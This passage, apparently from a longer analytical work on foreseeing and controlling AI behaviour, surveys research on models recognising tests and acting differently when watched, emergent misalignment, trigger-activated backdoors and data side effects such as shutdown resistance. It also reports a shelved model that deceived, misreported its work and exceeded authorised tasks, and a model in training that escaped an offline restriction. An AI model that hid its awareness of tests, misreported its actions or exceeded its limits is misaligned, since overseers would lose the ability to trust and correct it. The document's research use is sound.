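Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) identifies three ways to measure it: asking the model, looking for mentions of a test in its written reasoning, and examining its internal activity.

Evidence that a model recognizes a test usually comes from its written reasoning. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 10 to 15 percent of behavioral audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models.

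A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's results for two later Claude models:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The models' answers to the direct question suggest that the newer one was more aware of tests, although their unprompted remarks suggest the opposite. The answers aren't conclusive, because asking about a test may give a model an idea it didn't have before. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

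Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it whether it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calculated the average difference in internal activity and used it to score other prompts in six open models. At each model's best layer, the scores correctly distinguished a real prompt from a test prompt in more than 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the scores were only weakly related to whether a reply contained such a sign. However, pushing the internal activity in the "test" direction made the models mention tests more often.

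*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used it in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough*, a secondhand account, reports Anthropic's figures for how often the model suspected a test as 26 percent on one coding benchmark and under 1 percent in real use. If these figures are roughly right, the rate of suspicion can differ greatly between tests and real use.

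Researchers cannot easily tell whether such methods work, because they have no independent record of what the model recognized. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training an open model to print a special symbol in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The model printed the symbol in nearly all its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and in about 15 percent of its answers to prompts from real users. When told in its instructions that it was not being evaluated, it printed the symbol in less than 1 percent of its answers on every set of questions.

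The team then tested whether they could use three kinds of internal measurement to predict when the symbol would appear. The best version of each typically scored between 63 and 72 percent on the same scale, where 50 percent is chance. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none is reliable yet. But they studied only one model, and it was trained to signal its awareness, so real unspoken awareness might be harder to detect.

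### Whether the suspicion changes what models do

Recognizing a test distorts the results only if it changes how the model behaves. Donnelly and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models took covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes similar evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This would be expected if suspicion had been improving its behavior, but weakening those features may have changed other things too.

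However, a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behavior.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests. This fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. So these models weren't simply behaving better when tested. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Most of the changes for individual models were not statistically significant.

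A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that one model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Recording only whether the model suspected a test would not distinguish these two beliefs.

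A model can also change its behavior during a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. After the researchers removed every mention of a test they could detect from one model's reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points remained between tasks that looked like tests and tasks that didn't. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models change their behavior without mentioning a test.

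### Putting the belief in the table

In principle, a response table can handle these cases, because a condition already includes what the agent believes. "Asked for a refund while suspecting a test" and "asked for a refund while suspecting nothing" belong in separate rows, and Ismael's box gets a row for each prediction. But the testers still have to find out what the model does when it suspects nothing.

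Testers could make the test more convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic detail to an implausible task may not help. Some of the models that Nayan and colleagues studied seemed good at recognizing tests, but did no better than chance once the researchers controlled for format. A tester could see how such a model behaves under new conditions just by rewriting the questions to look like ordinary requests.

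Testers could also tell the model that it isn't in a test, but real users don't normally write that, and the model may not believe it. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, telling the model that it was in real use had much less effect than telling it that it was not in an evaluation, perhaps because a model can be in real use and under evaluation at once. Changing the model's internal activity directly doesn't depend on the model believing what it is told. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a study by Hua and colleagues, who used this method to make a specially trained model behave in a test as it did with real users. With an ordinary model, nobody would know in advance what behavior to compare the result with.

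The formula also provides a way to estimate m_U without a perfectly convincing test. If m_T and m_U stay the same across tests, the rate of misbehavior falls in a straight line as q rises. Suppose that in one test, the refund model suspects it is being tested in 80 percent of conversations and makes improper payments in 2 percent of all conversations. In a more convincing test, those figures are 30 percent and 7 percent. Extending the line to q = 0 gives an improper payment rate of 10 percent when the model doesn't suspect a test.

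This works even if the model mentions only a quarter of its suspicions. The testers would then record 20 percent and 7.5 percent instead of 80 and 30, but the line through those points would still reach 10 percent at zero. The method fails if the model mentions a larger share of its suspicions in one test than in the other. If it mentioned a quarter in the first test and half in the second, the line would reach 22 percent at zero. The two Claude models mentioned different shares of what they could recognize, so testers couldn't safely assume that the share stays constant. They would also have to make sure the second test wasn't more tempting.

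Observing real use fills in the missing rows without any of these assumptions, but customers then bear the consequences of the model's mistakes.

A developer who wants good behavior more than a forecast might instead use the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the refund model never makes improper payments when it suspects a test, the shop could add a test warning to every conversation. Whenever the model believed the warning, it would be wrong, but the shop would get the behavior it wanted, as with the contrary agent. The method would fail if the model learned to ignore a warning that it saw everywhere, and Nayan and colleagues' results suggest that the warning would make little difference to many models anyway.

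## What developers can change, and what others decide

A shop that adds a test warning to every conversation changes one of the conditions its refund model operates under. The model's developer can also retrain it, which replaces its response table, or limit or stop its release, so that some or all customers never use it.

A condition c = (i, u, e) has three parts: i is the instructions that the developer or the shop gives the model, u is what the user writes, and e is everything else that affects the reply, such as tools and files. The model does f(i, u, e). The three-row refund table held i and e fixed, so new instructions move the shop to three different rows of a much larger table. If the shop instructs the model never to pay people just because they claim to be administrators, it changes i but not f. The instruction works only if the model, as it already is, would obey it when a user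 made that claim.

Restricting permissions can change how a model acts or only what its actions achieve. If the shop removes the refund tool and the model detects this, the model is under a new condition and may act differently, perhaps by passing the case to a human. If the payment system rejects a refund the model ordered, the model acts as it did before and only the outcome changes.

If the shop relies on instructions alone to prevent improper refunds, it needs an i for which f(i, u, e) is never an improper refund, whatever u and e other people bring about. Finding one could require knowing a vast number of rows. Removing the model's ability to pay refunds requires almost no knowledge, but honest customers then have to wait for a human. Withholding the model protects customers from any harm it might do them, including harms nobody has thought of, but also deprives them of its benefits.

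### From training conditions to response tables

Let t be a model's training conditions, meaning its data, rewards and instructions. A second-order table would list the response table f that each t would produce. If we write the second-order table as a function F, then f = F(t), and the trained model's action under condition c is F(t)(c).

The refund model can keep to the policy, pay, or hand the case to a human. With three possible actions under each of three conditions, there are 3³ = 27 possible response tables. Suppose the developer wants to change only one row, so that the model hands over the case whenever a user claims to be an administrator. Nine of the 27 tables have a handover in that row, but only one of the nine leaves the other two rows unchanged. If she trains the model on examples of that handover, she may get that table, or a model that also hands over every urgent message.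 Even if she knows the current table perfectly, she knows only what to change, not which of the 27 tables her training would produce.

She knows only one entry of F, the table that her actual training conditions produced. Similarly, the manager's colleague knew only one entry of f, the model's first reply on Monday.

### What insecure code did to other answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, found a case in which training changed a model's behavior under conditions nobody had targeted. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized dataset, in this case 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention.

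The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised the Nazis, wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly malicious answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The team called this emergent misalignment, and Betley described it as "a totally accidental finding". The team had chosen the training data and could read all of it, but had not predicted the result.

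The same data had different effects on different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave malicious answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless someone asked it for code. An entry in the second-order table therefore has to specify the starting model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets that the original team used:

| What the user asked for | What the assistant wrote | Broadly misaligned afterward? |
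|---|---|---|
| Code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | Insecure code | No |

The replies in the first and third datasets are the same, so an auditor who read only the replies could not have told which dataset would cause the damage. Betley and colleagues suggested that providing flawed code doesn't imply bad intentions when the user asks for it, for example to use in a class, whereas slipping flaws into code for an unsuspecting user does.

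Training can also make such an effect appear only when a trigger is present. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a user asked for that format, it acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. The insecure-code result was somewhat similar, since GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when questions resembled the coding tasks from training.

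### Why it happens

OpenAI researchers found that many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model's only feedback was a score that a grader set higher for bad answers.

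Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from the text it is first trained on, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the kind of character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

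In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation and argue that the effect is an ordinary, predictable kind of generalization. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training questions. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.

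This is foreknowledge of part of a response table, but it has limits. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the model layer that worked best, so predictions about single questions would probably be worse. The distance also can't predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same user requests, so distances based on those requests are the same for both, but only the insecure one made the model malicious.

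Li and colleagues have stronger evidence that the details of the data matter. Changing only the format, for instance by recasting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They also tried to repair models by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that went with misalignment and removing it. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Wang and colleagues' features worked across all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, so the difference may be due to the models and methods used. Still, a developer couldn't safely assume that a repair found for one dataset would work for another.

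### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

Emergent misalignment at first looked easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested repaired models on questions with cues from the harmful training. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to answer as Python code. For the model trained on requests with a legitimate purpose, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

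| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data thus mostly hid the problem rather than removing it, while training on good data afterward removed nearly all of it. The last row qualifies the original finding that a harmless purpose prevents the effect. That finding still holds fairly well for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time with the same cue.

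Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behavior, so that the model can learn to produce it only on request. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without instructions, most of the inoculated models hardly ever called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. But the inoculated models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given the training instruction, and often did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

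These models shared the same training data and differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random elements of training. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90 percent of the time. Each entry in the second-order table therefore gives the probabilities of different response tables.

A developer who doesn't know what training will produce can still train many models and keep the ones that pass her tests. How well this works depends on which conditions she tests. Suppose that of 100 models, 20 are good, 30 misbehave only when they meet a trigger, and 50 misbehave openly. If her tests don't include the trigger, she removes only the 50 that misbehave openly. Of the 50 that pass, 30 have the hidden fault, so a model she picks from them at random is more likely than not to be bad.

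She could also try to remove the harmful data before training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculate the change that each training example would make to a model and compare it with the change that an unsafe answer would make. From a public dataset of 939,343 examples, they removed the 20 percent whose changes were closest to those of unsafe answers. An automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded up to 22 percent less often against models trained on the rest. Many of the removed examples look innocent, such as arithmetic problems told as stories and reports of tools that failed to run. But the method needs examples of the unsafe behavior for comparison. When Reddy and colleagues applied it to insecure code, they took these examples from models that were already misaligned, so in that case it explained a known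 problem rather than forecasting a new one.

### Forecasting a table before it exists

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how well forecasters can predict entries in the second-order table. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Forecasters had to give the probability that a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure in a given model.

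When Chen and colleagues simply asked advanced language models to predict failures, the models did little better than chance, and models forecasting their own behavior did worse than chance. A system that combined an AI's reading of the dataset with three other signals, including how common the failure was in earlier experiments, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a test balanced so that half the cases were failures, it was right 69.7 percent of the time. That makes it useful as a warning, but a developer who relied on it would be wrong about three times in ten. The failures were answers to multiple-choice questions. Removing the examples that the system flagged usually improved those answers, but it made little difference when an automated auditor held open-ended conversations with the models.

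Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way, such as making it resist shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of them predicted a side effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language model was correct in 86 percent. Picking out the side effect of a dataset chosen because it has one is probably easier than predicting whether a dataset will have any, which would explain why these results may look inconsistent with Chen and colleagues'. Since Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose side effects were hard to spot, their figures don't show how often ordinary data has side effects.

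Ye and colleagues cite an example from a commercial model. Anthropic found only after deploying Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset of business skills used to train the model had made it more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Who sets the remaining conditions

*AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) gives three reasons why a technology may have effects its makers didn't intend. The makers may have taken too little care to anticipate the effects. They may have been ignorant, meaning that they couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects. Or the effects may be indeterminate, because they still depend largely on people or events outside the makers' control. Knowing how a model would respond under every condition would remove a developer's ignorance about its responses, but the indeterminacy would remain, because she still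 wouldn't decide which conditions arose.

Users decide much of what an AI system does. Suppose a customer knows how a company's system responds to different refund requests, so he claims to be an administrator and gets his money. The developer may know the same responses and be watching the conversation. She can correctly predict the refund as soon as she reads his message, but unless she can stop the payment, he controls whether it happens. He chose his message after she had chosen the model and its instructions, and he knew how the system would respond. She could retrain the model that night, and he would then have to find another message that works. To protect against users like him, she needs to know the worst response that any message they can send would produce, since an average over the messages customers usually send would understate the risk.

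Business customers write many of the instructions. Dubiński and colleagues found that some of their inoculated models became misaligned when given the instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1. A company could write that sentence in good faith and trigger behavior that neither it nor the developer had seen. When developers let customers fine-tune a model, the customers also choose some of the training conditions. The developer can screen their data, but Chen and colleagues found harmful examples that OpenAI's filter missed.

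In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that the people who operate AI agents mostly set the agents' goals, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination. The system then chooses the steps, which they say reduces human control. People do have less control over the steps, but a passenger who can't drive may gain control over where he ends up. For the developer, letting the agent choose the steps means that each action helps create the next condition the agent will face.

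A customer might also send an AI agent to bargain with the refund model. Each agent's message then becomes part of the condition the other responds to next. Someone who knew both response tables and the opening message could predict the whole exchange, but the refund model's developer knows at most one of the tables.

A developer who releases a model's weights gives up most of her remaining control over it. Anyone with a copy can choose its instructions, connect it to any tools and train it further. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that nothing then stops people from undoing much of the model's alignment. Van de Poel recommends keeping earlier versions of a system so that people can go back to them if it changes for the worse. A developer can do this with a model on her own computers, but she can't recall copies from other people's. Knowing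 exactly what the original model does wouldn't help her much either, because the copies may behave differently under the same conditions.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI acted on what it knew about a model by not releasing it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

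Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy" when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. The two may be connected, since a model that has learned not to give up might also be less likely to stop and ask, but neither account establishes what caused the behavior. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Without the rates, outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

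OpenAI did not need to know which conditions would lead the model to exceed its authority. It only had to expect that this would happen too often under the conditions customers would create. Shelving the model did not change how it would respond to each condition, but it kept customers from putting it in any of them. The forecast may therefore never be tested, because nobody will see how customers would have fared with the model unless OpenAI releases it.

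Withholding a model from customers does not change conditions inside the company. Mint reports that on September 20, 2026, a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools until it had further safeguards.

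During those hours, OpenAI had the information and presumably the means to stop the run, but the run continued. The reports don't explain the delay. But in any large company, the person who learns how a model behaves may not be the one who can change it. A tester may know which message triggers a refund, an engineer may be able to retrain the model, and an executive may decide whether to sell it. If the tester's report never reaches the other two, the company has both the knowledge and the means, but nobody in it can use one to guide the other. The British and the Russians in Naumov and Yuan's example had the same problem as long as only the Russians knew where the mines were.

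### God, Diana and the developer

The God of Molinism and Mele's goddess Diana each have some powers that the developer lacks, and lack one that she has.

| | God in Molinism | Diana | Developer of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the agent's response table before making the agent | Completely | As far as her plan requires | Only by rough forecast |
| Can choose what the table says | No | Yes, exactly | Yes, with side effects |
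| Chooses the agent's circumstances | Yes | Foresees them, and sets the first ones | Only some of them |
| Can test the agent and start again | Has no need to | Has no need to | Yes, until copies are out of her hands |

The comparison with God holds for a developer who adjusts a model's instructions and permissions without changing the model itself. She too takes the conditionals as given and looks for circumstances in which the agent will do what she wants. But no one can choose a circumstance God would have avoided unless he has foreseen and allowed it, while the developer's customers may know the table of conditionals as well as she does and can choose circumstances she didn't foresee or would have avoided.

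A developer who trains a model to get a particular behavior is like Diana, but works with less precision. Diana picks f knowing what f(c\*) will be, while Betley and colleagues picked their data and found out afterward what else they had changed. Developers of current models have settled much less about what their models will do than Diana settled about Ernie.

The developer has an advantage over both because she can correct her mistakes. She can train a model, run it under thousands of conditions, discard it and try again, which partly makes up for not knowing the second-order table.

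Suppose Maria, who would keep the lost wallet in all three circumstances, were a language model. God would have to accept that she would keep it. Diana would have made a different Maria from the start, knowing how the rest of her life would go. A developer could train Maria on examples of people returning wallets until she returned this one, but would then have to check whether the training had had unintended effects, such as making her give her own wallet to strangers.

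## Whether accountability amounts to control

A developer who has trained a model and checked it for unintended effects may also be accountable to other people for what it does. A regulator might ask why she released it, and a court might make her pay for damage it caused. The model could also be accountable to the developer, if it is capable of that. These two relations are separate, because she could be accountable for the model even if it isn't accountable to anyone.

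### Answering for what one does not control

Under strict liability, a person has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it escapes and hurts somebody. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrongdoing. If a delivery driver on his rounds carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer usually has to compensate the cyclist, even if the employer was miles away and had no idea it would happen.

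The employer had some power, since she hired the driver and could have taken him off the road. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The employer can therefore be accountable for an accident she did not foresee and could not have stopped when it happened.

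A person can also have control without being accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces the concept of accountability to William I of England, who in 1085 required all the property holders in his realm to give a count of what they owned. He didn't have to account to them in return, and this didn't reduce his control over the kingdom.

So being accountable for something is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. A more promising idea is that whoever holds people to account gains control over them. On this view, William had some control over his landholders because they had to report to him.

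### Control over the person who answers

Bovens, a scholar of public administration, calls the party that has to explain itself the actor and the party that judges it the forum. A forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office. A company that only publishes its test results is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the results and the company need not face any consequences if they are bad.

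In *Accountability*, Lindberg (2009) classifies accountability as one method of limiting power, alongside economic pressure, public shame and violence. He thinks Jeremy Bentham captured the reason for accountability: "The more strictly we are watched, the better we behave." Bovens likewise says that accountability is partly about prevention, although the actor gives the account after the fact. He thinks the possibility of sanctions makes the difference, whether or not the forum imposes them.

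Suppose a developer could save $200,000 by skipping a test for improper refunds, and a regulator would find out one time in four. A fine of more than $800,000 would make skipping the test cost more, on average, than it saves. If the developer runs the test for this reason, the regulator has changed what she does without fining anybody. Like Black, the neurosurgeon whose machine never had to intervene, the regulator can get a result by being ready to act, but it also needs the developer to know about the threat, which Black did not.

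Some restraints control officials without holding them to account. Mulgan, in *'Accountability'*, argues that the word has spread well beyond its core sense of being called to account and now covers other ways institutions control officials. He warns that this may weaken the importance of outside scrutiny. For example, a locked safe stops a clerk from stealing, but the clerk doesn't have to explain anything to anyone. If people call the lock "accountability", they may not notice that nobody is checking the books.

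In Lindberg's scheme, one party answers to another with respect to a domain, which can include what third parties do. For example, a minister can hold a senior official to account for decisions about junior officials. Similarly, a regulator can hold a developer to account for a model's behavior, but the threat of a fine influences the developer, and it changes the model only if she changes it in response.

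So by threatening the developer, the regulator can get from the model only what the developer could already get from it. Suppose every training method the developer knows leaves the refund model with some hidden phrase that makes it pay. Doubling the fine won't produce a model without such a phrase. It might lead her to withdraw the model or remove its access to payments, which may be what the public wants. It might also lead her to pay for research into better training methods, which would eventually increase what she can do.

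A law that punishes a developer only for faults she knew about gives her a reason not to look for them. Under strict liability, she pays whether or not she knew, so she does better to find the fault first. Strict liability could therefore lead her to learn more of the model's response table than a law against knowing wrongdoing would.

A forum may not have the power to fine people for bad results. Lindberg holds that accountability requires only a right to punish someone for failing to inform or explain. He points out that many ombudsmen can go to court to get information from an office but can't punish it for its decisions. A regulator with only this power would have good control over whether a developer explained herself but much less over what she did. Bovens allows for a stronger power by counting a veto as a possible consequence. A forum that can block a release can intervene directly,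 and would keep that power even if it never asked for an explanation.

### Whether a model can answer for itself

Suppose the refund model makes an improper payment and the shop's support manager asks it why. It replies that the customer said he was an administrator. This looks like accountability because the manager gets an explanation and, if she finds it inadequate, can ask the developer to retrain the model.

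The model's explanation may be false. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and models can suspect a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. A manager who knew the response table could check the explanation by looking up whether the model would have paid without the claim. But then she would be relying on the table, and the explanation would add little.

It is even less clear that retraining is a consequence for the model in the way a fine is for a company. Sanctions deter people because people know about them and want to avoid them. The prospect of retraining can affect the refund model only if its instructions mention retraining or its earlier training has made it sensitive to such prospects. If the shop adds a line saying that models that make improper payments are retrained, and the payments stop, the shop has found a better row of the table. If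 the developer retrains the model, she replaces the table. Neither requires the model to understand that it did wrong.

Lindberg also says that puppets can't legitimately be held accountable, because they act as extensions of someone else's will. Only an actor with some discretion has anything to answer for, so accountability is most useful where control is incomplete. A manager who lets an employee decide on discounts has good reason to ask why he gave one, but little reason to ask a cash register to justify its total. The more decisions a shop leaves to its model, the more it would gain if the model could explain them truthfully.

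Full responsibility seems to require more than discretion. According to *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023), people become moral agents by coming to see their actions as their own, and to see themselves as members of a community with shared norms who can properly be praised and blamed. A language model can produce sentences claiming all of this, but the sentences don't establish that it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether designed agents could ever be responsible, but the developer's control doesn't depend on the answer. She can instruct, retrain or shut down a model even if it is accountable to nobody or isn't a moral agent.

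### The responsibility gap

If the model can't answer for what it does, people will look to its makers. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines this would be unjust. One of his examples is an elevator system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, at great cost. The argument goes roughly like this:

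1. The system keeps learning while it is in use, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a given situation.
2. Someone who can't predict what a machine will do doesn't have enough control over it.
3. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they don't sufficiently control.
4. So it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the executive's wait.

The machine's operator is in the same position, according to Matthias, so nobody is responsible.

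The first step is true of individual waits, but a manufacturer may still know how often such waits happen. Suppose the elevators answer 2,000 calls a day and strand someone once in 10,000 calls. Somebody will be stranded about once every five days, although the manufacturer can't say who. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it can't rule out errors. But a manufacturer who knows the rate and installs the system anyway has chosen to accept that rate, and people can reasonably ask why.

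Another of Matthias's examples supports this reply. A program looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it wrongly report cancer in healthy patients more often. Matthias holds that the programmer did the best he could and so isn't responsible for the false alarms. That may be a good defense of the design, but it doesn't show that the programmer lacked control, since he could have chosen fewer false alarms and more missed cancers.

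The first step also applies differently to current language models. Ordinary ones don't change their weights while talking to customers, so their response tables stay the same from one conversation to the next. Their developers fail to predict their responses mainly because there are too many conditions to test.

The second step is the weakest. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without predicting anything, and the elevator manufacturer could add a rule that any call left unanswered for three minutes gets the next free elevator. That rule would probably have saved the executive's meeting, whatever the system had learned and even if no one had foreseen the problem. Foresight alone would not have been enough. A manufacturer who knew about the wait a week ahead but couldn't change the system could only have told the executive to take the stairs.

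Matthias replies that no human can supervise every decision of a system that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building, because it works too fast and handles too many variables. This shows that people can't approve each action, but it doesn't rule out fixed limits. Those limits may have drawbacks. For example, a rule that makes an elevator interrupt its other trips to rescue one passenger may keep twenty others waiting.

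Whether the third step is true depends on what "responsible" means. Van de Poel and Sand accept that blame requires control, but they think a duty to explain oneself requires much less. If a man suddenly slaps the person he is talking to, she is entitled to ask him why. If he answers that he has a condition that causes seizures, she shouldn't blame him, but it was still reasonable to ask, because asking required only a reasonable suspicion that he had been in control. He may also have a duty to help her if she is hurt, even though he couldn't have prevented the slap.

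The argument therefore shows at most that nobody is to blame for the executive's wait. The manufacturer may still have to explain it and pay for it. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility together with legal responsibility, including liability, so his conclusion is broader than his argument supports.

A gap in blame isn't always a problem either. Matthias describes a simpler case, in which a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. He says nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Most people would accept this. They would be less forgiving of a manufacturer that chose an unpredictable design when a more predictable one would have worked. Matthias thinks there is often no such alternative, because simpler programs can't handle the tasks people want these machines to do. Where that is true,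 the manufacturer has a much better excuse.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners worried about autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over them without agreeing on what that meant. It had to require more than a human presence, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but may know too little to make a real decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control.

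A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The philosopher Robert Nozick had used tracking to define knowledge. On his account, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they wouldn't believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask the same kind of question about systems, such as whether a weapon would detect children if they were at a target, and whether it would hold its fire because its users have reason to spare them.

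A good record is not enough to answer these questions, because they are about a response table. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. It actually relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The refund model could similarly have been responding to people's claims to be administrators and not to their authority. Its decisions would still have looked sensible if only real administrators had made that claim.

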